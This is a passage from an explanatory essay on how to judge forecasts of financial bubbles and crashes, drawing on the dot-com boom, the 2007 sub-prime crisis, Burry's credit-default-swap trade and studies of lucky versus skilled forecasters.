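3. One seller can't burst the bubble. It bursts when a certain fraction of the professionals have sold, or at the latest when it reaches a maximum size.
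4. Each professional therefore weighs what she earns by staying against what she could lose. She sells when the yearly crash rate, as she sees it, exceeds the shares' yearly gain over cash divided by the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out.
5. She expects the others to reason in the same way, so everyone waits for a while after noticing, and the bubble keeps growing long after enough people know about it to end it.

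If the bubble bursts because traders sell, the fraction B of the price that disappears is:

B = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−λD)) / λ

In this formula, g is the growth rate of the share price, r is the interest rate on cash, λ is the yearly rate at which a mispricing is likely to begin, and D is the time it takes for enough professionals to notice. If the price grows at 25% a year, cash earns 5%, λ is 10% and D is three years, then B is 52%. In the simplest version of the model, the crash comes about 3.7 years after the mispricing began, and each trader stays in for about eight months after noticing it.

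In this example, selling makes sense only if the risk of a crash is above 0.20 / 0.52, or about 38% a year. A trader who puts that risk at 25% should therefore stay invested, even if she is certain that the shares are overpriced.

The example also shows a flaw in the price-level test. After the crash, the price returns to where it would have been if it had grown only at the rate of interest since the mispricing began, which is about 20% above its level on the first day of the bubble. Someone who identified the bubble that day would fail the test, and so would anyone who warned in roughly the first nine months. Yet someone who sold on the first day, held cash earning interest and bought back after the crash would break even, and anyone who did the same later but before the crash would come out ahead. The S&P 500 after Greenspan's speech looks much like this.

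The model gives skeptics a reply to a common objection, that if prices were too high, smart investors would already have sold. It doesn't show that any particular boom is a bubble, because it assumes the mispricing from the start. Its price path is also much tidier than a real one.

### Hedge funds in the technology boom

Smart investors did not sell technology stocks early. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the quarterly share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. Hedge funds, which are private funds for rich clients and institutions, can bet against shares as well as buy them. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the most expensive technology stocks, which made up 21% of the market.

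The filings leave out short sales, so the funds might also have been shorting the technology shares they held. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' monthly returns and found that they rose and fell with technology shares too much for short sales to have canceled out the holdings. Only funds that specialized in short selling bet against technology, and they started only after July 1999.

The hedge fund managers seem to have traded technology stocks skillfully. Their average stake in a technology stock was largest one quarter before its price peaked, at 0.54% of the company, and had fallen to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no such advantage. With only 12 quarters of data, this could still be partly luck. Later work by Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011)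 is consistent with these results. It found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology shares as prices rose, and that when prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before.

Julian Robertson of Tiger Management thought technology shares were absurdly expensive and sold nearly all of his in 1999. In the last quarter of that year, clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of his main funds. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, he announced that he was closing the fund.

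Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, also bet on a collapse, in the spring of 1999. He gave up the bet when the collapse didn't come, and over the summer the Soros firm's technology holdings rose from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%. A lot of new money came in. Then the market fell, and he resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, as quoted by Abreu and Brunnermeier.

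Robertson was right about prices, and his timing was off by only months. He still failed the money test because his clients didn't stay long enough to benefit. That failure is a fair basis for deciding whether to invest in his fund, but it isn't enough to judge whether he understood technology shares.

### Warnings for people who aren't trading

The third test is whether the warning helped someone who had a different decision to make. Early warnings often do better on this test because precautions can be much cheaper than a short sale.

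Suppose an engineer in 1997 can earn $5,000 a year more at an internet company than at an older firm, and expects that a crash would cost her $40,000 in lost wages. If a warning persuades her to stay at the older firm, she comes out ahead as long as the crash arrives within eight years. A warning three years before the peak would therefore help her, though it could ruin a short seller. In general, caution pays if the wait in years is shorter than the loss avoided divided by the yearly cost of the precaution.

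Regulators, who aren't trying to make money, need even more time. Greenspan said in the same speech that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens the real economy. An economist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought Greenspan was looking ahead, because if the Dow Jones index, then at about 6,400, reached 8,000 by the spring, the Fed would be unable to raise interest rates without crashing the market. On that view, a warning in 1996 was well timed, because in 1999 it would have been too late to act gently.

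A warning has to change something in order to help, and Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech achieved very little as a guide to policy. The Dow opened 2.2% lower the next morning but recovered most of that by the close, and shares kept rising for another three years, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*. The Fed raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997, then left them unchanged for more than a year. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* recounts that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin had advised Greenspan not to comment on share prices, because it was "likely to backfire and hurt your credibility".

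The weakness of this test is that almost any warning could have helped somebody, and a defender can always imagine such a person after the fact. The scorer should therefore name the person, the decision and the yearly cost of caution before checking the outcome. The scorer should also count the harm from false alarms. A regulator who tightens the rules after every warning will hold back a lot of useful investment, and the engineer who turns down a good job for ten years has lost $50,000.

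### The cause of the crash

The fourth test protects against lucky forecasts. In the late 1990s the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 70%, because he expected the millennium bug to make computers fail. Share prices collapsed in 2000, but the computers had worked. Anyone who sold their shares because of the bug would have done well without understanding anything about the boom.

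This is the slowest of the four tests, because historians can take decades to agree on what caused a crash. It is also easy to apply too strictly. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, unexpected news can burst a bubble even if it has nothing to do with the value of the shares, because it gives traders a signal to sell together. If the bubble survives the selling, those who sold learn that fewer people had noticed the bubble than they thought, and they buy back in, which temporarily strengthens it.

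The scorer should look for the weakness the forecaster named and ignore what triggered the crash. A skeptic who said in 1998 that internet companies would run out of cash before they made a profit was right, whatever event started the selling. This approach favors vague forecasters somewhat, since "prices are too high" is compatible with nearly every crash, so the named weakness should be one that could turn out not to exist, as Yardeni's did.

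### "Off on timing"

Experts in other fields also say that they were only early. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a project of almost 20 years in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a range of experts to predict future events. Part of the project tested whether they changed their minds as much as they should have when they were wrong, and many did not. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists the excuses they used to protect their views, including "off on timing", "close call" and bad luck. Tetlock found the problem was worst among experts who explain most things with one big idea, which fairly describes many people who forecast crashes and many who forecast endless growth.

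The standard he used was Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a skeptic is 80% sure that there is a bubble. She thinks a crash within two years has an 80% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if she is wrong. Two quiet years should then lower her confidence to:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%

If she says that she was merely off on timing and remains 80% sure, she is ignoring her own numbers.

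Suppose instead she had said from the start that the date was very uncertain, with a 44% chance of a crash within two years if there is a bubble and 19% if there isn't. The same two quiet years should then lower her confidence only to 73%. Her timing defense is legitimate because she allowed for a late crash in advance. But further quiet years should still lower her confidence. After eight, it should be 48%, which means she should think it slightly more likely than not that there was never a bubble.

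A skeptic can claim to have been early only if the weakness she named is still there. If she expected a crash because companies had no profits, and they have since become profitable, she can't keep the forecast and give a different reason for it. She should also set a new deadline.

### How the window picks the winner

One of the best-known bets on a forecast shows how much the result depends on the dates. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had argued that a growing population was running out of resources. If Ehrlich was right, raw materials should become more expensive. Simon let him choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting September 29, 1980. After adjusting for inflation, all five were cheaper in 1990, so Simon won.

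Simon always admitted that he could have lost, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, though many people have treated the result as proof that human ingenuity beats scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) used the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 to work out who would have won in other decades. Ehrlich would have won most of the bets, and by a wide margin. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as Simon selling Ehrlich's metals short, so his result depended on the starting price as well as the long-run trend. Metal prices had climbed steeply in the 1970s, so 1980 was a good time to bet against them.

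Changing a bet's end date can help the losing side. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet, on trends between 1994 and 2004, and Simon turned it down. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* discusses a study that found Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on the terms they proposed, but Simon's result improved when the researchers extended the period to the latest data. Some of the trends were also nearly certain, such as the decline in farmland per person as the population grew.

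Simon won the 1980 bet fairly, since both men had agreed on the dates. But one window says little about who had the better theory. The remedy is to try every window, as Kiel and colleagues did, and the same can be done with the dot-com boom. Imagine a skeptic who gave an identical warning at the end of each year:

| Warning given at the end of | S&P 500 at the October 2002 low, compared with the day of the warning | Nasdaq, same comparison |
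|---|---|---|
| 1995 | +26% | +6% |
| 1996 | +5% | −14% |
| 1997 | −20% | −29% |
| 1998 | −37% | −49% |
| 1999 | −47% | −73% |

The 1995 warning fails the price-level test on both indexes. A reader who sold the S&P 500 then and bought Treasury bills would have been slightly worse off than one who kept the stocks, even at the market's bottom. The last three warnings pass easily, although she made the same claim each time. A scorer should show the whole table. If there is room for only one result, it should be for her first warning, because a reader who trusted her would have sold then, before the later warnings.

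## The 2007 sub-prime crisis: who warned, when and of what

The economist Dean Baker warned of an American housing bubble in August 2002 and kept warning until prices fell. He was four, five or six years early, depending on which event counts as the crash.

### From house prices to Lehman Brothers

The crisis took more than two years to unfold.

| Date | Event | Months after the peak |
|---|---|---|
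| July 2006 | House prices in 20 large US cities peak at about twice their level in 2000 | 0 |
| April 2007 | New Century, one of the largest sub-prime lenders, files for bankruptcy | 9 |
| August 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds that hold US mortgage bonds | 13 |
| December 2007 | The US recession begins | 17 |
| September 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | 26 |

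Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, put the fall in those 20 cities at more than 30% by the end of 2011. Falling house prices don't close banks by themselves, though. The damage spread in steps:

1. Lenders made home loans to people with weak credit. Many of the loans had a low interest rate for two years and a higher one for the next 28, so borrowers planned to replace the loan before the rate went up.
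2. The lenders sold the loans to Wall Street banks, which combined thousands of them into bonds. Investors in the riskiest slices took the first losses in exchange for higher interest, and rating agencies gave the safest slices their top grade, triple-A.
3. While house prices rose, a borrower who fell behind could refinance or sell. Few loans went bad, so lenders relaxed their standards further.
4. When prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth and could do neither. Defaults surged, and the bonds lost value.
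5. Banks and funds had bought many of the bonds with money borrowed for short periods. In August 2007 their own lenders began refusing to renew those loans, because nobody could tell who held the bad bonds.
6. Banks that needed cash sold what they could, which pushed prices down and caused losses at other banks. Lehman ran out of willing lenders in September 2008.

The investor Steve Eisman told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in an interview (FCIC, 2010) that the system "worked fine as long as everyone could refinance". He said that by 2006 about half of the loans came with little or no paperwork, and everyone had borrowed too much to absorb a loss. For example, a bank with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own capital loses all its capital if the assets fall by 3.3%.

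Every forecaster's lead time (the gap between the warning and the event) changes by up to 26 months depending on which event is chosen. It should be measured to the 2006 peak for a forecast that house prices would fall, and to August 2007 for a forecast of trouble in the mortgage market or at banks. Few of the warnings described anything as specific as Lehman's collapse, though that is the date most people remember.

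### Seven warnings

Besides Baker, the best-known forecasters of the crisis are Shiller, Raghuram Rajan (then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund), the hedge fund manager Michael Burry, the stockbroker Peter Schiff, and the economists Nouriel Roubini and Steve Keen.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Stated horizon | Cause named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | August 2002 | House prices will fall 11–22% | Slower growth in "the months ahead", then a fall | Prices have outrun rents |
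| Shiller | June 2005 | Housing feels like the stock mania of late 1999 | None, but the comparison suggests months | Hype and herd behavior |
| Rajan | August 2005 | Finance has become a risk to the economy | None | Bad incentives in deregulated markets |
| Burry | 2005–2006 | The mortgage market will melt down | Second half of 2007 | Ever riskier loans to weak borrowers |
| Schiff | May 2006 | The housing bubble will burst | Soon | Too much debt and too little saving |
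| Roubini | August 2006 | The housing slump will cause a US recession | 2007 | Poorer households will spend less |
| Keen | December 2006 | Australia will have a recession | It may already have begun | Private debt growing too fast |

Baker's claims come from his 2002 paper, *The Run-Up in Home Prices*. *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, by Gerardi, Foote and Willen, quotes Shiller's remark to *Barron's*. Burry described his letters to clients in a newspaper article, which RealClearMarkets reprinted as *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (2010). *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) collects the other four.

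In the next table, the lead times are in months. Burry's run from December 2005, since he dates his first letters to that year.

| Forecaster | To the house-price peak | To August 2007 | To Lehman | What the forecast got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 47 | 60 | 73 | Prices rose for almost four more years, then fell further than he expected |
| Shiller | 13 | 26 | 39 | Late 1999 was only months from the stock market's peak |
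| Rajan | 11 | 24 | 37 | Too general to miss, since it had no date |
| Burry | 7 | 20 | 33 | Very little, if his letters said what he remembers |
| Schiff | 2 | 15 | 28 | He also expected the dollar to collapse, but it rose in late 2008 |
| Roubini | 1 month after it | 12 | 25 | The recession began only in the last month of 2007 |
| Keen | 5 months after it | 8 | 21 | Australia avoided a recession |

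Roubini and Keen also gave earlier warnings. In summer 2005 Roubini predicted that house prices would fall by at least 30% after inflation within three years, but they fell more slowly. Keen says he became alarmed in December 2005 and began giving interviews about it. Counting from then would add a year to his lead times.

Baker made the best argument, though his timing was the worst. He showed that house prices had risen nearly 30% more than inflation since 1995, while rents had risen less than 10% more. Similar gaps in the late 1970s and late 1980s had later closed. A record share of rental homes was empty, so rents were unlikely to catch up. He also expected a wave of mortgage defaults to put "serious stress" on the banks, which is roughly what happened five years later.

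A report carried by USC Lusk Center (2002) described a press call that home builders had held to dispel talk of a bubble. It quoted a bank economist who blamed such talk on people who had decided to be negative. Baker repeated his case in October 2003, and the next year he offered $1,000 for the best argument that there was no bubble. He sold his own Washington apartment in May 2004, sure that prices nearby would "plummet". According to Bezemer, the neighborhood's average price rose until November 2005 and then fell by 13%.

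Baker's 2002 warning roughly breaks even on the price-level test, because the 20-city index bottomed in early 2012 at about its late-2002 level. Consumer prices had risen by more than a quarter by then, so houses were much cheaper in real terms, and Baker had stated his forecast mainly in those terms. But a family that waited for the crash before buying had to wait about a decade for those prices.

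Shiller was more cautious than his reputation suggests. Case and Shiller (2003) found that house prices had kept in line with incomes in most states. Their evidence for a bubble came mainly from a survey of recent buyers in four metropolitan areas. Buyers in Milwaukee expected prices to rise by 11.7% a year over the next ten years, and those in San Francisco expected 15.7%. At those rates, prices would triple in Milwaukee and more than quadruple in San Francisco. One critic suspected that the buyers had answered without thinking about compound growth.

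Many experts who worried about the American economy expected a different crisis. In *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, published by Columbia's Committee on Global Thought, the historian Adam Tooze argues that they were watching the trade imbalance with China when they should have been watching banks' balance sheets. Schiff's mistake about the dollar is an example. The dollar would have fallen if foreigners had stopped lending to the United States, but in the panic investors rushed to buy it.

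### Bezemer's list

After the crash, many officials said that nobody had predicted it. Bezemer searched for people who had, and kept those who met four conditions:

1. They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
2. They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained the link.
3. They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
4. They had attached some timing to it.

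Twelve people passed, including Baker, Shiller, Roubini, Schiff and Keen. Rajan failed because he had not indicated when trouble might come. Burry, who warned his clients in private letters, isn't among the twelve.

Bezemer knew the stopped-clock objection, which is also made in City A.M.'s *Ignore the cranks* against people credited with predicting the crash. He answered that lucky guessers would share little theory, whereas his twelve forecasters all paid attention to debt and to how borrowing had pushed up asset prices. He concluded that economists should build models around balance sheets, and in the Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* he argued that such models can identify a bubble in time.

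Bezemer started with successful predictions and looked for what they shared. Since worrying about debt is very common among people who predict crashes, he would probably have found the same worry in a group of lucky guessers. His argument from a shared theory would work if he had started with everyone who worried about debt in, say, 2000 and counted how many were right.

The shared theory is also rather loose, since Shiller relied on surveys of home buyers and the British writer Fred Harrison on an 18-year cycle in land prices. The timing condition was loose enough that the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer met it with a 2001 forecast that the housing bubble would implode "in the foreseeable future".

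Bezemer graded his twelve forecasters leniently. In November 2006 Baker forecast that the US economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by 2%, but Bezemer called the forecast "only slightly premature". In 2009 he counted Keen's prediction of an Australian recession as a success, based on official forecasts that turned out to be too pessimistic. He also credited Roubini with predicting that share prices would plunge towards the middle of 2007, but the S&P 500 didn't peak until October.

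Wynne Godley is the strongest case on the list because he used an explicit model and published numbers. In April 2007 he and his colleagues forecast that US growth would slow almost to zero by 2008 and then recover to about 3% in 2009–10. The Congressional Budget Office expected growth to average 2.85% from 2007 to 2010. The economy shrank by more than 2% in 2009, so Godley was too optimistic, but he was much closer than the official forecasters. One good forecast justifies testing his kind of model on other booms, but it isn't enough to show that the model works.

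### The informed optimists

Gerardi and colleagues, three economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, reviewed what other economists wrote about house prices during the boom. A few were firmly pessimistic and others firmly optimistic. Most were agnostic, meaning they saw some signs of overpricing but wouldn't call it a bubble.

The most influential optimists were Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai. They objected in 2005 that comparing prices with rents, as Baker had, ignores the cost of owning a home. That cost includes interest, property tax, maintenance and a premium for risk, minus tax breaks and the expected rise in the home's price. If owning and renting cost the same, then:

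price / yearly rent = 1 / (yearly cost of owning, as a share of the price)

When the yearly cost of owning a house falls from 6% to 5% of its price, the justified price rises 20%, from 16.7 to 20 times the yearly rent. Interest rates had fallen a lot, so high prices could be reasonable. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai found little evidence of a bubble at the end of 2004, even in San Francisco, Boston and New York.

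Himmelberg and his colleagues made a sound point about interest rates, which Baker had only partly answered by arguing that rates, adjusted for inflation, were no lower than in the mid-1990s. But their formula is very sensitive to expected price growth. If owners expect prices to grow by one percentage point a year less, the cost of owning rises from 5% back to 6%, and the justified price falls by 17%. Himmelberg's team sensibly used average growth over 25 years rather than growth during the latest boom. Even so, a model like this can't rule out a crash, because a change in expectations is enough to cause one.

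Other optimists cited different evidence. Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach pointed out that houses had improved in quality, and that lower interest rates and higher incomes had increased the mortgage available to a typical family by 130% between 1990 and 2003. Margaret and Gary Smith compared houses with similar rental homes in ten markets and found only one, San Mateo County in California, clearly overpriced. They thought homes in San Bernardino County were cheap in 2006, but prices there then roughly halved.

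Even economists who thought houses were overpriced expected a gentle decline. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin calculated that rents had dropped to 3.5% of house prices by 2006, from at least 5% before 1995. They estimated that prices might fall by 3% a year if the ratio returned to 5% by 2012. Prices fell by about 30% in three years.

### How Wall Street managers treated their own homes

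These economists had no money at stake in their forecasts. Cheng and colleagues studied middle managers who traded and packaged mortgage bonds, and who did have money at stake. If the managers knew a crash was coming, they should have been careful with their own homes.

The researchers took 400 of these managers from the attendance list of an industry conference held in January 2006 and compared their property records with those of 400 share analysts and 400 lawyers from other fields. In 2005, the mortgage managers bought 12 second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The managers were also slightly less likely to sell that year, and their homes performed worse over the whole decade. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the boom and bust were more extreme than in New York.

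Buying a house isn't proof of optimism. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the study's premise "somewhat flimsy", citing the mansion bought by the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for betting against mortgage bonds. The managers' pay had also risen sharply, and people tend to buy nicer houses as they get richer. Cheng and colleagues checked for this and found little evidence that the managers spent more cautiously, relative to their incomes, than the other groups. The managers also sold many of the homes soon afterwards, which suggests they hadn't expected their pay to fall.

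The study is good evidence against the idea that Wall Street as a whole knew what was coming. It doesn't show what individual traders thought about sub-prime loans, since they probably didn't have one themselves. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), an earlier draft, found that real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the mortgage managers, so some informed people may have been more careful.

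### What was knowable

Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the optimists were wrong but not unreasonable. They argue that economic theory gives little guidance about the correct price of a house, and they make the familiar point that investors would already have bet against housing if it had been obviously overpriced. The second argument is weaker for houses than for shares, because there was almost no way to bet against houses until banks began selling insurance on sub-prime bonds in the mid-2000s.

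Baker still thinks the housing bubble was easy to see. Baker and Merling (2016), in *The Housing Bubble*, argue that rents had barely outpaced inflation and that a near-record share of homes stood empty, so there was no shortage to explain the prices. He can fairly say this, because he published the same argument in 2002. But his evidence looked much the same for four years before prices fell, so it was of little use for predicting when they would fall.

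Some people who were right had poor arguments. In 2005 Krugman claimed that bubbles form on the coasts, where building is difficult, and can't start where land is plentiful. But two of the most extreme booms and busts were in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which are surrounded by empty land. The investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini, who made a fortune from the crash, noticed that prices had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation until 2000 and by over 7% a year since. They concluded that prices had to drop by almost 40% to return to the trend. Gerardi and colleagues write that this logic would earn a zero in an undergraduate finance exam, because prices need not return to a trend. The arithmetic is also odd, because after five years of 7% growth, a drop of about 24% would return prices to the trend.

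According to earlier research by Gerardi, Willen and others, investors in 2006 knew that sub-prime loans would lose a lot of money if house prices fell, but thought a large fall was very unlikely. A bank or regulator could have acted on this without predicting house prices, by asking whether the bank would survive a 30% fall. Greenspan told Congress in February 2005 that he didn't expect a collapsing housing bubble and that a modest fall in prices would not be "a particular problem".

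The run on the banks was probably the hardest part to foresee. Michael Lewis later wrote *The Big Short*, the best-known book about the people who bet on the crash. But The New York Review of Books points out that in early 2007 he was mocking people who feared derivatives, which include insurance on mortgage bonds.

### Burry's trade

Burry got closer to the date than anyone else in the table because he studied individual loans. As he recalls in an article excerpted in *Why Didn't the Fed See the Crisis Coming* (2010), he began to worry in 2003, when lenders brought back interest-only mortgages. During 2004 he saw them offer these loans to more and more people with weak credit. The low introductory rates on many sub-prime loans ended after about two years, so payments on the riskiest loans of 2005 would rise in 2007, a date he could not have found from house prices and rents.

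Michael Burry's fund, Scion Capital, managed $600 million at the end of 2004, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Burry Bio*, and mostly bought shares. He couldn't sell sub-prime bonds short because the slices he wanted were too small to find and borrow. Instead, according to Shortform's *Dr. Michael Burry*, he used credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the losses if a bond fails to pay. He bought them from banks such as Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs but avoided Bear Stearns and Lehman, in case a crash left them unable to pay him. He also wanted contracts that paid out as losses occurred, so he wouldn't have to wait for a bond to fail completely.

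In *The Big Short*, Lewis puts the premium for insuring triple-B bonds, the kind Burry wanted to insure, at about 2% a year, so insuring $100 million of them cost about $2 million a year. The bonds would become worthless if the loans behind them lost 7% of their value. If the loans lasted five years, Burry could lose at most $10 million on such a contract and might collect $100 million. He would expect to profit if he put the chance that the bonds would become worthless above roughly 10%, so the trade alone doesn't show that he was sure they would.

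These terms made being early much cheaper than it was for someone who shorted the Nasdaq in 1996. But the premiums add up when the position is large relative to the fund. For example, a $600 million fund that insures $1.5 billion of bonds pays $30 million a year, or 5% of its money, while its clients see other funds make profits.

The fund also had to report the value of its swaps before they paid out, and the banks that sold swaps strongly influenced those prices, so a correct bet could appear to be losing money for months. Kyle Bass, another investor who bet against sub-prime, complained to the official inquiry that Bear Stearns would never admit that prices were falling, although many other firms were trying to lower theirs, according to notes of his interview (FCIC, 2010).

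Scion lost about 18% in 2006, by Lewis's account, while the stock market rose. Many of Burry's investors thought he had picked shares well but shouldn't be betting on mortgages, and demanded their money back. On November 7, 2006, he wrote them a guide to the trade, which Market Folly's *Michael Burry & Scion Capital's Primer on Credit Default Swaps* (2010) later republished. He also moved the swaps into a separate account that investors couldn't withdraw from. This made them furious, and some threatened to sue, but it allowed him to keep the trade. Robertson had no such protection when his clients left Tiger Management.

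Burry's forecast came true in 2007, when defaults rose and the banks finally raised the price of the swaps. He had sold them all by April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, so his profit didn't depend on that failure, which most people now associate with his forecast. *Michael Burry*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the profit at more than $700 million for his remaining investors and $100 million for himself. He closed the fund in 2008. In 2010 he was still angry with the investors who hadn't believed him, according to Opalesque's *Michael Burry, the genius who saw financial crash, uses liquidated fund site* (2010).

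Michael Burry's fund returned about 489% after fees from November 2000 to June 2008. HoldLens' *Michael Burry's Big Short* gives that figure as the return on his bet against sub-prime mortgages, but it also includes several very good years in shares. The bet made a profit of over $700 million for a fund of about $600 million, which suggests that it roughly doubled the investors' money.

In *I Saw the Crisis Coming. Why Didn’t the Fed?*, Burry (2010) reports that Greenspan, when asked about him that year, called his insights a "statistical illusion" and suggested that he might just have been lucky at flipping coins. The comparison is unfair, because Burry named the loans, the mechanism and the half-year. But his account relies on his memory of private letters, which a scorer would want to see.

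### Scoring Baker and Burry

Baker and Burry both expected mortgage defaults to hurt the banks, so the yearly log score can use the start of a US banking crisis as the event for both. As benchmarks, it uses the yearly crisis rates that Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found, which are 4% in an ordinary year and 14% in the household "red zone" of fast-growing debt and house prices. The 14% rate fits the United States of 2002 to 2006 better, but nobody had calculated it at the time.

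Neither man published yearly probabilities, so these are assumptions:

- Baker: 40% every year from January 2003. He thought a fall was likely within months or a few years, and serious trouble for the banks likely after that.
- Burry: 10% for 2006 and 70% for 2007. If 2007 had passed quietly, he is assumed to have said 50% for 2008.

If the crisis began in August 2007, Baker's forecasts covered four years without a crisis and then the year it began, so his score is 4 × ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −2.96. Burry's covered one year without a crisis and then the year it began, so his score is ln 0.9 + ln 0.7 = −0.46. If the crisis began with Lehman's collapse, each has one more year without a crisis.

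| Forecaster and start of the crisis | Own score | 4% benchmark | 14% benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, August 2007 | −2.96 | −3.38 | −2.57 |
| Baker, Lehman | −3.47 | −3.42 | −2.72 |
| Burry, August 2007 | −0.46 | −3.26 | −2.12 |
| Burry, Lehman | −2.00 | −3.30 | −2.27 |

The two men's scores cover different years, so each is comparable only with the benchmarks in its own row. Baker narrowly beats the 4% benchmark if the crisis began in 2007 and narrowly loses to it if the crisis began in 2008. He loses to the 14% benchmark either way. If he meant 20% a year, his score for August 2007 improves to −2.50, slightly better than both benchmarks. He therefore predicted the date about as well as the historical rate for a country in a credit boom. That is respectable for someone who identified the boom in 2002, when most economists saw nothing wrong.

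Burry beats both benchmarks whether the crisis is dated from August 2007 or from Lehman's collapse. With the August 2007 date, what happened was about five times as likely under his assumed probabilities as under the 14% benchmark, compared with only 1.3 times as likely with the Lehman date. August 2007 is the fairer choice because he had predicted trouble in the mortgage market.

A ratio of five to one would be fairly strong evidence if someone had picked Burry's fund at random in 2005, but people know about his letters because the trade worked. Thousands of hedge funds were operating at the time, and nobody has scored the managers who were just as sure of other predictions.

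## What one correct crash call says about the next

Many fund managers were making forecasts at the same time as Burry, so a few were bound to name the right year by luck. They are hard to tell apart from the ones who understood something.

Suppose 200 forecasters each name one year in the next ten for a crash. Of these, 190 are guessing and have a 10% chance of being right, while the other ten have real skill and a 50% chance. When the crash comes, about 19 of the guessers and five of the skilled forecasters will have named the right year. Only about 21% of those 24 have any skill, though all of them will look skilled.

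A correct call is still evidence of skill, raising the chance of it from 5% to 21%. It is much weaker evidence that the forecaster will call the next crash. Someone picked at random from the 24 has an 18% chance of naming the year of the next crash, compared with 12% for someone picked from the original 200.

The share of skilled people among those who were right depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check:

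| Assumption | After one correct call | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 have skill and are right 50% of the time | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| 10 of 200 have skill and are right 30% of the time | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 40 of 200 have skill and are right 50% of the time | 56% | 86% | 97% |

These guessers each name only one year, so they at least risk being wrong. Someone who predicts a crash every year will correctly predict every crash that happens.

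### Denrell and Fang's study of bold forecasts

In their 2010 paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the business school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang make the stronger claim that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

Their field data came from a Wall Street Journal survey that asks about 50 economists every six months to forecast inflation, growth and similar figures. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. They then compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. Economists who called more of the extremes were less accurate overall. Denrell (2013) said in an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the analyst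 with the most extreme hits, six, missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%.

Sung Won Sohn, one of their examples, came first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough, decided that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation. In the two previous rankings he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

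A simple model shows why this happens. Two economists see the same indicator of next year's inflation, and half of its variation is noise. The careful one discounts it by half, which is the best use of it. The excitable one takes it at face value. If everything follows a bell curve, and "extreme" means the highest 2.3% of outcomes, their records look like this:

| | Careful | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
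| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme outcomes predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme forecasts that come true | 61% | 18% |

The excitable economist predicts ten times as many of the extreme outcomes and will win most of the prizes, but is the worse forecaster. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives the same explanation: people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls. As the last row shows, the careful economist rarely makes extreme forecasts, but they are usually right.

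A forecaster with good judgment may still make bold forecasts. CXO Advisory summarizes a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters who are rewarded for beating rivals rationally state more extreme probabilities than the evidence supports.

A review on the investing site Daily Speculations criticized Denrell and Fang for using only three years of data and an unfamiliar measure. It also argued that their main result, a correlation of 0.53 between correctly calling extremes and average error, was partly built in. That is true, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will catch more extremes and also have larger average errors. But that is roughly what Denrell and Fang were trying to show, and their two laboratory experiments support it.

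The short period is a bigger problem when applying the result to crashes. The United States had no recession or financial crisis between mid-2002 and mid-2005, so a forecaster who was good at predicting them had no chance to show it. The 20% threshold could also be very low. Short-term interest rates were about 1% in late 2003, so a forecast of 1.25% would have counted as extreme.

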